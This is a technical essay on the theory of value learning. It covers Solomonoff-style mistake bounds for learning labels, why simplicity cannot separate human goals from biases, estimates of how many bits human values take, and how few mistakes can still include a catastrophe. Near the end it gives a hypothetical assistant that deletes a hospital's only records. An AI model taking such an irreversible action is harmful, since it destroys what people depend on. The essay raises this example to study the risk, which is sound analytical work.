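In a stream of cases and labels, a case may take thousands of symbols to describe, while a yes-or-no label takes one. The $K$ in the mixture bound is the description length of the process that generates the whole stream, so it includes everything needed to generate the cases.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, illustrate the problem with a learner that must tell black-and-white films from colour ones by their mp4 files. The rule should be fairly easy to learn. A program that produces realistic films would be far more complex, and it isn't clear what a realistic probability distribution over films would be. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits and the film generator takes a million. The bound then limits the expected errors on the labels to about 694,000, whereas the limit for the rule alone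 would be about 693. If no computable process generates the films, the bound doesn't apply.

The extra errors can be real, because a hypothesis about the stream gains weight by predicting the cases well even if it is wrong about the labels. Suppose hypothesis A has the right rule for the labels but models films as coin tosses, while hypothesis B has a wrong rule but a better model of films. If they start with equal weight and B gives the first film $2^{40}$ times the probability that A does, B outweighs A by about a trillion to one before the first label, and the mixture predicts B's wrong label. The true label then refutes B, but another hypothesis with a good model of films and a different wrong rule can take its place. The mixture also contains a hypothesis with both the right rule and a good model of films, but its prior weight is low because its program must specify both.

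### How fast do errors on the labels add up?

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff's predictor can learn a pattern that fixes only some of the data. In their simplest example, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. They proved that the predictor learns this pattern and any other computable pattern of this kind. At the positions the pattern fixes, the predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1, however irregular the rest of the sequence is.

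Their result depends on normalising the predictor, a technical step that hardly matters elsewhere in the theory. Some programs stop or loop forever, so the raw mixture leaves some probability for the sequence ending, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Normalising rescales the two so that they add up to exactly 1. Lattimore and colleagues found that without this step, the predictor never converges on some sequences of repeated bits.

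They didn't establish how fast the errors shrink. They hoped that the total error at the fixed positions would be at most proportional to the description length of the pattern, as it is when a program generates the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that it isn't. For some computable patterns, there are arbitrarily long sequences, of length $N$, on which these errors add up to at least the order of

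$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}.$$

The expression grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, it is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for $2^{1000}$ bits. But it has no upper limit, and the same thing can happen with a classifier that labels every case 0.

Raising the errors to a power above 1 makes their sum finite. Let $e_n$ be the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the wrong bit at a position $n$ that the pattern fixes, and let $k$ be the length of a program that checks whether a string fits the pattern. For any fixed power $\gamma > 1$, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that

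$$\sum_n e_n^{\gamma} \;\le\; O\!\left(k^{2\gamma}\, 2^{\gamma k}\right).$$

The bound is exponential in $k$ because the paper's proof multiplies each error by about $2^k$, the inverse of the pattern's prior weight. In the ordinary mixture bound, the total depends only on the logarithm of that factor. The paper leaves open whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general.

They do have one for labels. Suppose a $k$-bit program computes the label from the case within some computable time limit, set in advance. Then for any cases in any order, the errors on the labels satisfy

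$$\sum_n e_n^{\gamma} \;\le\; O\!\left(k^{1+\gamma} (\log k)^{2\gamma}\right),$$

where the hidden constant depends on the time limit. The proof adapts the halving argument. It follows the answer that most of the remaining classifiers give, and the true classifier can part ways with the majority only about $k$ times.

If a learner always picks the likelier label, a finite sum of squares limits its mistakes. Each mistake adds at least $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$ to the sum, so the number of mistakes is at most four times the sum. The slow growth of the unsquared sum therefore matters only for a learner that guesses at random in proportion to its probabilities.

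### Taking the cases as given

A predictor can also treat each case as an input and assign probabilities only to labels. In the film example, A and B would still have equal weight after the first film, because neither gains weight by predicting the film itself. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for such a predictor, the plain errors on the labels add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. This holds for every computable classifier and every sequence of cases, without a time limit. The proof is the same as for the mixture bound, except that the product contains only label probabilities. Solomonoff's bound for questions and answers is low for the same reason.

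The table gives limits on the sum of squared errors for two program lengths. It leaves out unknown constants, which multiply the first two rows and are added to the third.

| Predictor | What fixes the labels | Limit | $k = 20$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts cases and labels | any computable pattern | $k^4\,4^k$ | about $10^{17}$ | about $10^{614}$ |
| Predicts cases and labels | a classifier with a time limit | $k^3(\log_2 k)^4$ | about 3 million | about $10^{13}$ |
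| Takes cases as given | any computable classifier | $k \ln 2$ | 14 | 693 |

The first two rows give upper bounds from particular proofs, and the true totals may be far lower. Still, the only useful guarantee for a 1,000-bit rule is the one for a predictor that takes the cases as given.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a similar bound for a predictor that still predicts the whole stream. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's probabilities everywhere else. The two do equally well on the cases, so any advantage of the hypothesis comes from the labels. Over the whole sequence, this advantage in log loss is at most the rule's description length times $\ln 2$, plus a constant.

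The ordinary mixture contains no such hypothesis in general, because no program can compute the mixture's predictions. Kusum avoids this problem by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs that can consult it. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the device answers at random. No ordinary program can implement it exactly, so this is a theoretical result.

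Kusum's version also covers rules that give only a range, such as "at least 90 per cent of people would reject a request of this kind". If the rule has a 100-bit description, the expected number of rounds in which the predicted probability falls more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,500, ignoring the constant. People's reactions may well follow loose rules like this more often than exact ones.

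A value learner should therefore judge hypotheses by how well they predict labels given the cases. A reward model already does this, because it learns to predict human ratings of an answer from the question and the answer. A language model that learns to predict whole transcripts, some of which contain ratings, is instead judged on all the text. Nearly all of its training loss comes from text other than the ratings, so a low total loss guarantees little about how well it predicts them.

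### Learning the rater's errors

Even when a predictor predicts only labels, those labels can be wrong, because each comes from a person who may misread the case, get tired or be swayed by a confident tone. The "true hypothesis" in the theorem is the whole process that produces the person's verdict, including any such mistakes, so the bound counts errors in predicting ratings.

Random slips mostly increase the number of labels the learner needs, but it learns raters' systematic errors. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, describing raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". An error with a short description adds little to $K$, so the bound guarantees that the learner soon reproduces it.

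For example, suppose a mentor's considered standard takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a bias that takes another 20 bits makes the mentor's ratings wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A halving learner that sees the rating after every decision makes at most about 1,020 mistakes in predicting the ratings. Over a million decisions, 50,000 of the ratings are wrong by the mentor's own standard, and the learner agrees with at least about 48,980 of these. A learner that applied the standard perfectly would disagree with the ratings 50,000 times, so it would do worse by the theorem's measure.

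If a designer decides that the ratings are the target, the learner only has to predict them, but it then can't do better than its raters. To do better, it needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Paul Christiano observes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that describing human decisions accurately does not show how to separate the good part from the bad part. He recommends that research on inferring goals pay particular attention to modelling mistakes.

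The simplest approach assumes that people pursue their goals perfectly, which is false. Another is to program in the exact ways people fall short, but nobody knows these. Filan (2020) describes this dilemma when introducing an interview with Rohin Shah, who instead tried to learn people's biases and goals at the same time.

### Three goals that fit the same choices

Learning both at once has a difficulty that more data can't remove. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents their goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where the policy $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation.

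Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers and always prefers the longer one. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Goal | Planner | What a learner with this goal would write |
|---|---|---|
| accurate answers | can't check the facts, so takes length as a sign of accuracy, and picks what looks best | accurate answers |
| long answers | sees the length correctly, and picks what looks best | long answers |
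| inaccurate answers | can't check the facts, so takes length as a sign of accuracy, and picks what looks worst | inaccurate answers |

Suppose a rater prefers a long, false answer to a short, true one. One hypothesis is that the rater wants true answers but is biased toward long ones, so the choice was a mistake. Another is that the rater wants long answers. If the first hypothesis takes 10 bits more to describe because it includes a bias, a universal prior gives the second 1,024 times the weight of the first. Both hypotheses give every label the same probability, so the labels never change this ratio. The learner can predict every rating correctly and still be almost certain that the rater wants length for its own sake.

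The third pair reverses both the goal and the planner of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The reversal takes only a few extra bits. If it takes two, the pair with the opposite goal has a quarter of the original's weight, and no number of labels changes that ratio.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the real goal

The general argument applies even when the learner knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, including what they would do in situations that never occur. Every possible goal still fits that policy, because a planner can ignore its goal and carry out $\pi$.

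A preference for short descriptions is the usual way to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it fails here:

1. Running a planner on its goal yields the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore also most of a program for $\pi$, and no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
2. Some useless pairs are hardly longer than $\pi$. One has an empty goal and a planner that just carries out $\pi$. Another has the goal "do what $\pi$ does" and a planner that maximises immediate reward. Reversing the goal and planner of this pair gives a third.
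3. The useless pairs are therefore among the simplest ones that fit, and the real pair has an opposite of about the same length.

This assumes a programming language in which short programs can do things like reverse a goal. It fails in a language that encodes the real pair as a single symbol, but someone would have to know the real pair already to design that language. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the planner with the empty goal takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

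Choosing the wrong goal can lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to a learner that makes no assumptions about the planner. Whatever this learner does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some goal that fits the behaviour. The mistake bound doesn't limit this loss, because all the pairs of planner and goal that fit the behaviour make the same, correct predictions.

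Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the real pair is much more complex than the useless ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The real pair would have to specify the size of every such bias, whereas a planner with an empty goal has no biases because it has nothing to get wrong. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine them.

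This part is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. It shows that the real pair is complex, but the useless pairs could be just as complex. If people's behaviour does arise from goals and biases, the shortest program for that behaviour may have to contain them. A useless pair built from this program would then be slightly longer than the real one. Simplicity would still be a poor guide, because a difference of a few bits leaves the useless pairs with a substantial share of the weight, and no observation of behaviour can reduce that share.

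One might also object that the argument proves too much, since the history of the universe can also be split into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. For example, the laws could be empty and the starting conditions could list everything that ever happens. An absurd split is harmless if the aim is only to predict what happens next. The split between goal and biases matters for a value learner because it will adopt the goal and discard the biases.

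### Can modest assumptions about people close the gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. They point out that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. If a designer can find a small set of them, a learner might get the rest from data.

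Two assumptions are enough to identify what the rater who prefers long answers wants. The first is that people pick what looks good to them, which rules out the pair with the goal of inaccuracy. The second is that people's goals stay the same when they learn more facts. The designer can then tell the rater which answer is accurate and see which one the rater picks. If the rater now picks a short, accurate answer over a long, false one, the rater wanted accuracy; otherwise, the rater wanted length. Without the second assumption, the test can't show what the uninformed rater wanted, because learning the facts might have changed the rater's goal from length to accuracy.

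Looking inside the person's head also requires assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The steps of her reasoning would show which of these opposite goals she has, but only to someone who already knows which part of her brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's mood.

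One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's shorter statement of the argument, replied that there are plenty of natural assumptions to choose from. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the idea that he wanted the opposite of what he did. Other commenters suggested assuming that the planner is quick to run and that people are much better than chance at achieving their goals.

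Armstrong agreed that the extreme cases are easy to reject and that each takes at most one bit. But he expected a great many other wrong goals to be simpler than the real one, so ruling them all out would amount to specifying the real goal by hand. The reader answered that a single test excludes large groups of goals at once. Armstrong was not persuaded that a few simple tests would suffice, because nobody had stated the assumptions in enough detail to make the inference work.

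The assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want can be wrong, even though it sounds obvious. If people's actions are making the future worse in ways they don't foresee, a learner that makes this assumption could conclude that they want the worse future.

The reader's reply is strong against the most extreme goals, such as wanting the opposite of everything one does. It is much less convincing for ordinary biases, where the wrong goal looks sensible in every situation and differs from the right one only in some. People's success in understanding each other shows that workable assumptions fit in a human brain, but it doesn't show how many bits it would take to write them down. The labels can't supply those bits, so they have to come from the learner's prior or from some other kind of evidence.

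## How many bits do human values take, and how many can prior knowledge supply?

Nobody has measured the length of the shortest description of human values. Estimates for related quantities run from a few thousand bits to more than $10^{14}$. Most label counts grow in proportion to $K$, so it matters a great deal which end is right. The estimates differ partly because some describe a person's values, others describe the whole person, and others cover only what a learner doesn't already know.

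### A long list or a narrow bottleneck?

"Complexity of value" is the forum LessWrong's name for the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a major theme of Yudkowsky's writing. The wish to survive explains many human choices, but people also want other things. The philosopher William Frankena listed what many cultures value for its own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. His list ends with "etc.", so it may leave out a great deal. One hypothesis is that natural selection turned each pressure on our ancestors into a separate drive. If so, there is no reason to expect a single formula behind these drives.

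A companion thesis, the fragility of value, holds that losing even a small part of this description could ruin the result, just as getting one digit of a phone number wrong connects you to a stranger rather than to someone 90 per cent like your friend. For example, a future that respected every human value except novelty might consist of people reliving one optimal experience forever. If the thesis is right, a good approximation isn't enough, and the relevant $K$ is the length of a nearly complete description.

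Neither thesis gives a number of bits. Frankena's list fits in a few hundred characters, but a machine that has to apply "just distribution of goods and evils" to cases also needs the meanings of those words, which take most of the bits to specify. According to the forum's page, though, the morally relevant values may be a smaller, more manageable subset.

The opposing case also starts from evolution. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. If a few numbers drive behaviour, a learner needs to estimate only those. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in its figures.

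Some measurements are consistent with this. In *Who Owns That?* (2026), which compares how people and language models judge ownership, 18 independent patterns of variation account for 80 per cent of the variance in human responses. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) summarises each person's tastes in a small set of numbers. When estimated from 100 ratings, these numbers explained more than 80 per cent of the differences between people in how much they liked abstract art.

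But values that vary along only a few dimensions can still take many bits to describe. A thermostat setting takes only a few bits because the thermostat already exists. Similarly, a few numbers can record how much a person likes abstract art, but they don't describe what makes a picture abstract. They describe how people differ to someone who already knows what people have in common. Human values could therefore take many bits to describe from scratch but few for a learner that already knows a lot about people.

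### What the genome limits

The best-known attempt at an upper limit uses the genome. Gelbart (2013), in *Compressing genomes*, counts about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). A program that simulated human development from a genome would describe whatever people value innately. Such a program needn't be much longer than the genome, apart from the physics and chemistry it has to simulate, which are the same for every organism.

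The useful part of the genome is probably much shorter. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, recognisable repeats make up 46 per cent of the genome and coding genes only 2 per cent. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) reports estimates of 200 to 800 million bits of useful information. The post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests that the genome-based limit may be one or two orders of magnitude too high, which would reduce it from 6 billion bits to between 60 and 600 million.

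One commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* objects that DNA is more like a seed, and that the procedure that grows an organism from it, which includes protein folding, is more complex than the seed. The reply there is that such procedures can't create useful design out of nothing. The video game Minecraft generates worlds from a seed number, but someone who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds to find it. This seems right for anything evolution had to select for, because the laws of chemistry contain no design for a human brain.

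But the limit covers only what is innate. People's loyalties, religion and sense of fairness also depend on how they grew up, so a program that reproduced an adult's values would need the relevant experience as an extra input, whose length can't be inferred from the genome.

The limit also assumes unlimited computing power. Solomonoff's theorem makes the same assumption, so a genome-based $K$ can be used in it. But no practical learner could grow a simulated human from DNA to find out what people want. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* points out that even a mildly superhuman AI would need a description of the values that it could use directly, which may be much longer.

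### How long is a model of a whole person?

Christiano gave a far larger number in 2021, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing a paper on learning to imitate a person. He guessed that the prior weight of a correct model of that person is probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$, which corresponds to a description of more than $10^{14}$ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. A mistake bound of that size has no practical meaning, because a learner making one mistake every second would take about three million years to reach it.

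A model that predicts everything a person does has to include their memories, vocabulary, skills and moods, and how they type. Most of this has no bearing on what they value. A description of the person plus a rule for reading off their values is one description of the values, so the values can't take many more bits than the person and the rule together. They may take far fewer. (The rule itself has to separate goals from biases, which behaviour alone can't settle.)

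Christiano thought that a learner would first have to take in relevant facts about the world, but he expected the weight of the true model to remain quite low even then. Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, replied that ordinary observations remove wrong models very quickly. If the first thing the learner saw was the paragraph Cohen was writing, he thought that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each error cuts the number of those models in half, and the learner can shed an enormous number of bits on data that have nothing to do with values.

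### Counting only the missing bits

The conditional description length $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$ when it can read $x$. For example, Gelbart assumes for simplicity that every human genome differs from a common prototype at 0.1 per cent of its positions, or 3 million places. A reader who has the prototype needs about 39 million bits to list those places and the changes there, instead of 6 billion for the whole genome. An individual genome is as complex as the prototype, but its description is shorter because the reader already has more than 99 per cent of it.

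In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Alexey Chernov, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber prove that the same saving applies to mistakes. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor has already seen a string $x$ of length $l$. From then on, its total expected squared error is at most

$$\bigl[K(\mu \mid x) + K(l)\bigr]\ln 2 + \text{constant}.$$

The proof compares the predictor with a rival:

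1. The rival copies the universal mixture for the first $l$ symbols. It then starts afresh and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu \mid x)}$, so hypotheses that are easy to describe given $x$ get most of the weight.
2. To specify the rival, one only has to say when it starts afresh, which takes $K(l)$ bits plus a constant. The mixture's list includes the rival, because it admits any predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The mixture therefore gives the data at least about $2^{-K(l)}$ times the probability that the rival gives them.
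3. After the fresh start, the rival gives the future data at least $2^{-K(\mu \mid x)}$ times the probability that the truth gives them. Multiplying the two factors and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The paper illustrates the bound with a sequence that repeats one random image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. Solomonoff's original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, one for each bit of the image. After the learner has seen the image once, $K(\mu \mid x)$ is close to zero, and the new bound allows only a constant number of further errors.

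The $K(l)$ term is usually small. Even after $10^{15}$ bits of data, it is at most about 100 bits, plus a constant. It can't simply be dropped, because a learner can predict badly after seeing past data that is very atypical of the true process. A refined version of the theorem replaces $K(l)$ with a term that measures how atypical the past data is.

Now let $x$ be a language model's pretraining text, which it trains on before it receives any labels. The theorem then bounds the number of errors after pretraining by how much the text leaves undetermined. A stronger version requires a description only of what comes after $x$, so the process that generated the text can be arbitrarily complex. If the mentor's standard takes a million bits and the text determines all but 1,000 of them, the learner makes at most about 1,100 further mistakes, ignoring constants and assuming it has to predict only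 the labels.

### A bound on regret

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, treat background knowledge as something the learner can look up at any time. They call it $q$ and picture it as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program that can read $q$ can contain a short pointer to the text of *Hamlet* instead of the text itself.

Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and let $p$ be the code of any rival predictor. The learner's regret is the amount by which its log loss $L$ on some data $y$ exceeds the rival's. The theorem limits it:

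$$L(M^q, y) - L(p, y) \;\le\; I^q(p : y) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $I^q(p:y)$ is the number of bits by which reading $p$ shortens the description of $y$ for someone who already has $q$. A rival can therefore beat the learner only to the extent that its code contains information the learner couldn't look up about the data. Irrelevant information doesn't raise the bound. For example, a rival whose code includes infinitely many random digits has an infinite description, but the bound stays small because the digits contain no information about $y$.

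The result holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. If the rival predicts every label perfectly, its log loss is zero. As with the mixture bound, each wrong answer to a yes-or-no question adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, so the learner makes at most $I^q(p:y)$ mistakes plus a constant, or about one for each bit missing from its background knowledge.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that for a pretrained model, $q$ may stand for the training data or for the weights that the model learned from them. The choice matters because the weights can't contain more information about people than the training data and the designers' own knowledge supplied, and may well contain less. Both theorems describe an ideal learner that extracts everything relevant from its background knowledge, with no limit on computing time. A real network may have been trained on a fact about human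 values without being able to use it.

### Measuring what a pretrained model lacks

The ideal quantity is incomputable, but researchers can find short programs and measure their length. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. They build such programs from compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of additional weights. The length of each program is an upper limit on the number of bits the model lacks.

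A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter model called Olmo3 to 72.2 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 per cent. The best programs for following instructions, the tested task closest to doing what people want, were slightly more than 10 million bits long.

These totals depend heavily on the target score. Olmo3 reached 78.4 per cent in mathematics with a program of about 1.2 million bits. The last six percentage points took about 275 times as many bits as everything before them, although someone may find a shorter program. If values are fragile, the number of bits needed for a passable score is a poor guide to the number needed for an acceptable one.

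After further training on instructions and feedback, programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved the model's performance. Some of that training data came from the same tasks, which may explain part of the effect. The further training had moved the bits from the program into the weights. The measurements also cover only the finished program, and finding the right 4,000-bit prompt may take many more than 4,000 labels.

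### Compressing preferences into principles

A more direct approach is to compress the preferences themselves. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from a set of human comparisons and look for a short list of written principles, or constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the choices. A model proposes principles that could explain each comparison. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and tests it on the data. The constitution consists of the principles with the highest scores, counted as choices predicted correctly minus choices predicted incorrectly.

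Their main test used comparisons between language models' answers from the AlpacaEval dataset, 65 for finding the principles and another 65 for testing them. On the original data, the constitution made almost no difference to GPT-4o, whose prior knowledge had already supplied the bits needed to agree with most of the human choices. The researchers then reversed every choice. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. In a larger run with 324 comparisons in each half, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

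The reversed data have an even shorter description. If GPT-4o agrees with 27 per cent of the choices, an instruction to give the opposite of its usual answer would match 73 per cent. That is more than the constitution matches, and the instruction takes only about one bit. The method found a readable description, but not the shortest or the most accurate one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed data with the same constitutions, so how well a constitution works depends heavily on the model that uses it.

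*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examines that dependence with six language models and three datasets. Constitutions of up to 30 principles, interpreted by a language model, reproduced about 65 per cent of the choices that weren't used to select them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Thirty principles of 60 characters each take 14,400 bits before compression. By the formula for noisy answers, 65 per cent accuracy accounts for only about 0.07 of the one bit in each choice. Some of the remainder is noise in the labels, and some presumably reflects values that the principles miss.

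The principles don't determine a decision rule either. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the language model's overall judgement with a simple majority vote among the principles, the two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of choices. A better procedure for writing the principles raised agreement to 78 per cent. When different models considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent when the same model judged twice. A written constitution can therefore look much shorter than the rule it stands for, because each reader fills in the rest differently.

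### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, measures the information needed by how much agents must communicate instead of by description length. In this model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ tasks. Each task has an objective, a function that gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their expected values for every objective end up within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

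The assumptions are generous. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, their messages contain no noise, and each knows which states the others could initially tell apart. They don't have to share a prior, however. If each task has at most $D$ possible states, Nayebi proves that they can agree after a number of messages of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

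For one human, one machine and one task, the bound is of order $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a state, $D$ is about a million. With 100 features, $D$ is about $10^{30}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who start with the same prior need only on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,000 messages. Nayebi generalises this result to agents who may start with different priors, which adds the term in $D$.

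Under Nayebi's lower bound, any method of communicating needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Taken in base 2, the logarithm is about the number of bits needed to state a number between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 objectives, two agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 27,000 bits, ignoring constants. If every state of the world needs its own objective, $M$ is as large as $D$, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. For a narrower class of protocols, the lower bound includes $D$ as a factor even when $M$ is small. Limited computing power and noisy messages add further exponential overhead.

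These are worst cases, in which the objectives have nothing useful in common. If one short program computes all $M$ of them, a learner whose prior favours short programs can learn them from about as many bits as the program has, however large $M$ and $D$ are. Nayebi's result therefore shows only that human values take many bits to learn if they consist of many unrelated parts and the learner has no suitable prior.

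### Does pretraining escape the lower bound?

Suppose that human values are fragile and take many bits to describe, but that a learner could work out almost all of them from its training text if it knew what to look for. People would then have to supply only a pointer to the right part of what it has learned. One reply is that a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, which the learner must already have learned to tell apart. The lower bound applies to the total number of bits, whether they come from the training text or from people.

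That is correct, but some bits are much cheaper than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) contains on the order of $10^{15}$ bits, more than the network can store. People wrote most of that text for their own reasons, and it costs a developer far less per bit than a mentor's answers. If text can supply a million bits of the mentor's standard and only the last thousand have to come from labels, the lower bound on the total still holds, but the mentor does about a thousandth of the work.

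The number of bits needed to pick out human values from what a model has already learned depends on how many similar concepts it has also learned. A model that has read about human values has also read about what people praise in public and what earns high ratings. Ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand such candidates, but labels supply those bits only in cases where the candidates disagree.

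### Label counts for three values of K

In the table below, $K$ is the number of bits still missing when labelling begins. The counts use the bit-to-label conversions derived earlier. The training-set rows assume correct labels and 99 per cent confidence.

| Source of labels | $K = 10^3$ | $K = 10^6$ | $K = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal questions, every answer right | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
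| Ideal questions, a quarter of answers wrong | 5,300 | 5.3 million | 5.3 billion |
| Ideal comparisons, better option chosen 55 per cent of the time | 138,000 | 138 million | 138 billion |
| Random training set, error rate 1 per cent | 70,000 | 69 million | 69 billion |
| Random training set, error rate one in a million | 700 million | 690 billion | 690 trillion |

Someone who gives a label every 30 seconds for 2,000 hours a year produces 240,000 labels a year. With ideal questions and perfect answers, that person needs about a day to supply a thousand missing bits, four years to supply a million, and more than 4,000 years to supply a billion. With a random training set and an error rate of 1 per cent, those times rise to about three and a half months, 290 years and 290,000 years.

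A thousand bits is an optimistic figure for values, because the shortest useful programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for mathematics and translation were longer than that. Their programs for following instructions were about ten times longer than the figure in the middle column. A billion bits is somewhat more than the estimates of useful information in the genome, and would suit a learner that knew almost nothing about people. A large company could fund 4,000 person-years of labelling, but the learner would need that little only if its questions were ideal, and nobody knows how to find such questions for a rule of a billion bits.

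## Why can a learner that makes few mistakes still make a catastrophic one?

Even if people supply every missing bit and a value learner makes no more mistakes than the theorem allows, one of those mistakes can be catastrophic. A catastrophic mistake causes harm that nobody can undo and that may be far worse than the harm from any ordinary error. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records has made just one mistake, but it has done far more harm than an assistant that files a thousand emails in the wrong folders.

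### A limit on mistakes is not a limit on harm

A learner's total harm is at most the number of its mistakes times the harm of the worst one. If it makes at most 100 mistakes and none costs more than 50 dollars, it loses at most 5,000 dollars. If a single mistake can cost any amount, the total has no limit.

The loss bound described earlier has the same weakness, since for $K = 100$ it allows a total loss of about 139 times the largest possible loss even when the informed predictor loses nothing. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) extends the bound to losses of any limited range by rescaling them, which doesn't change what the learner does, but there is no bound if losses can be arbitrarily large. When the worst outcome is a million times as bad as an ordinary error, the bound allows a total loss equivalent to about 139 million ordinary errors.

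*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes the same point about regret relative to the best available policy. Standard guarantees assume a limit on the expected regret from any single action. The paper drops this assumption because a single action can be catastrophic. It keeps a limit on gains, since a single action rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

A learner that minimises expected loss takes severity into account, as in the cancer test example, so it can avoid some disasters even when it assigns them a very low probability. But this works only if the mixture gives the disaster enough probability. Assigning disasters an unlimited loss doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would then have to refuse every action that is disastrous under any of its hypotheses. A universal prior contains such a hypothesis for every action, including doing nothing.

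### When do the errors happen?

For a deterministic truth with $K = 100$, the limit of 69.3 expected errors averages 0.00007 per decision over a million decisions. That limit still allows near-certain error at any single decision.

The errors can also be concentrated in a few rounds. The limit of 69.3 applies to the total log loss. A round in which the learner gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 uses up 4.6 of it, so there can be at most 15 such rounds. If the learner gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the round uses up 13.8, which leaves room for five. All of these rounds could come after 999,000 correct decisions.

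For simpler problems, such as estimating a coin's bias, there are theoretical results on how accurate a learner is at a given time. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the universality of Solomonoff's predictor "precludes useful statements" about its accuracy at a given time. In 2007, Hutter likewise described the predictor as having strong bounds on its total error but weak bounds on its error at any single time.

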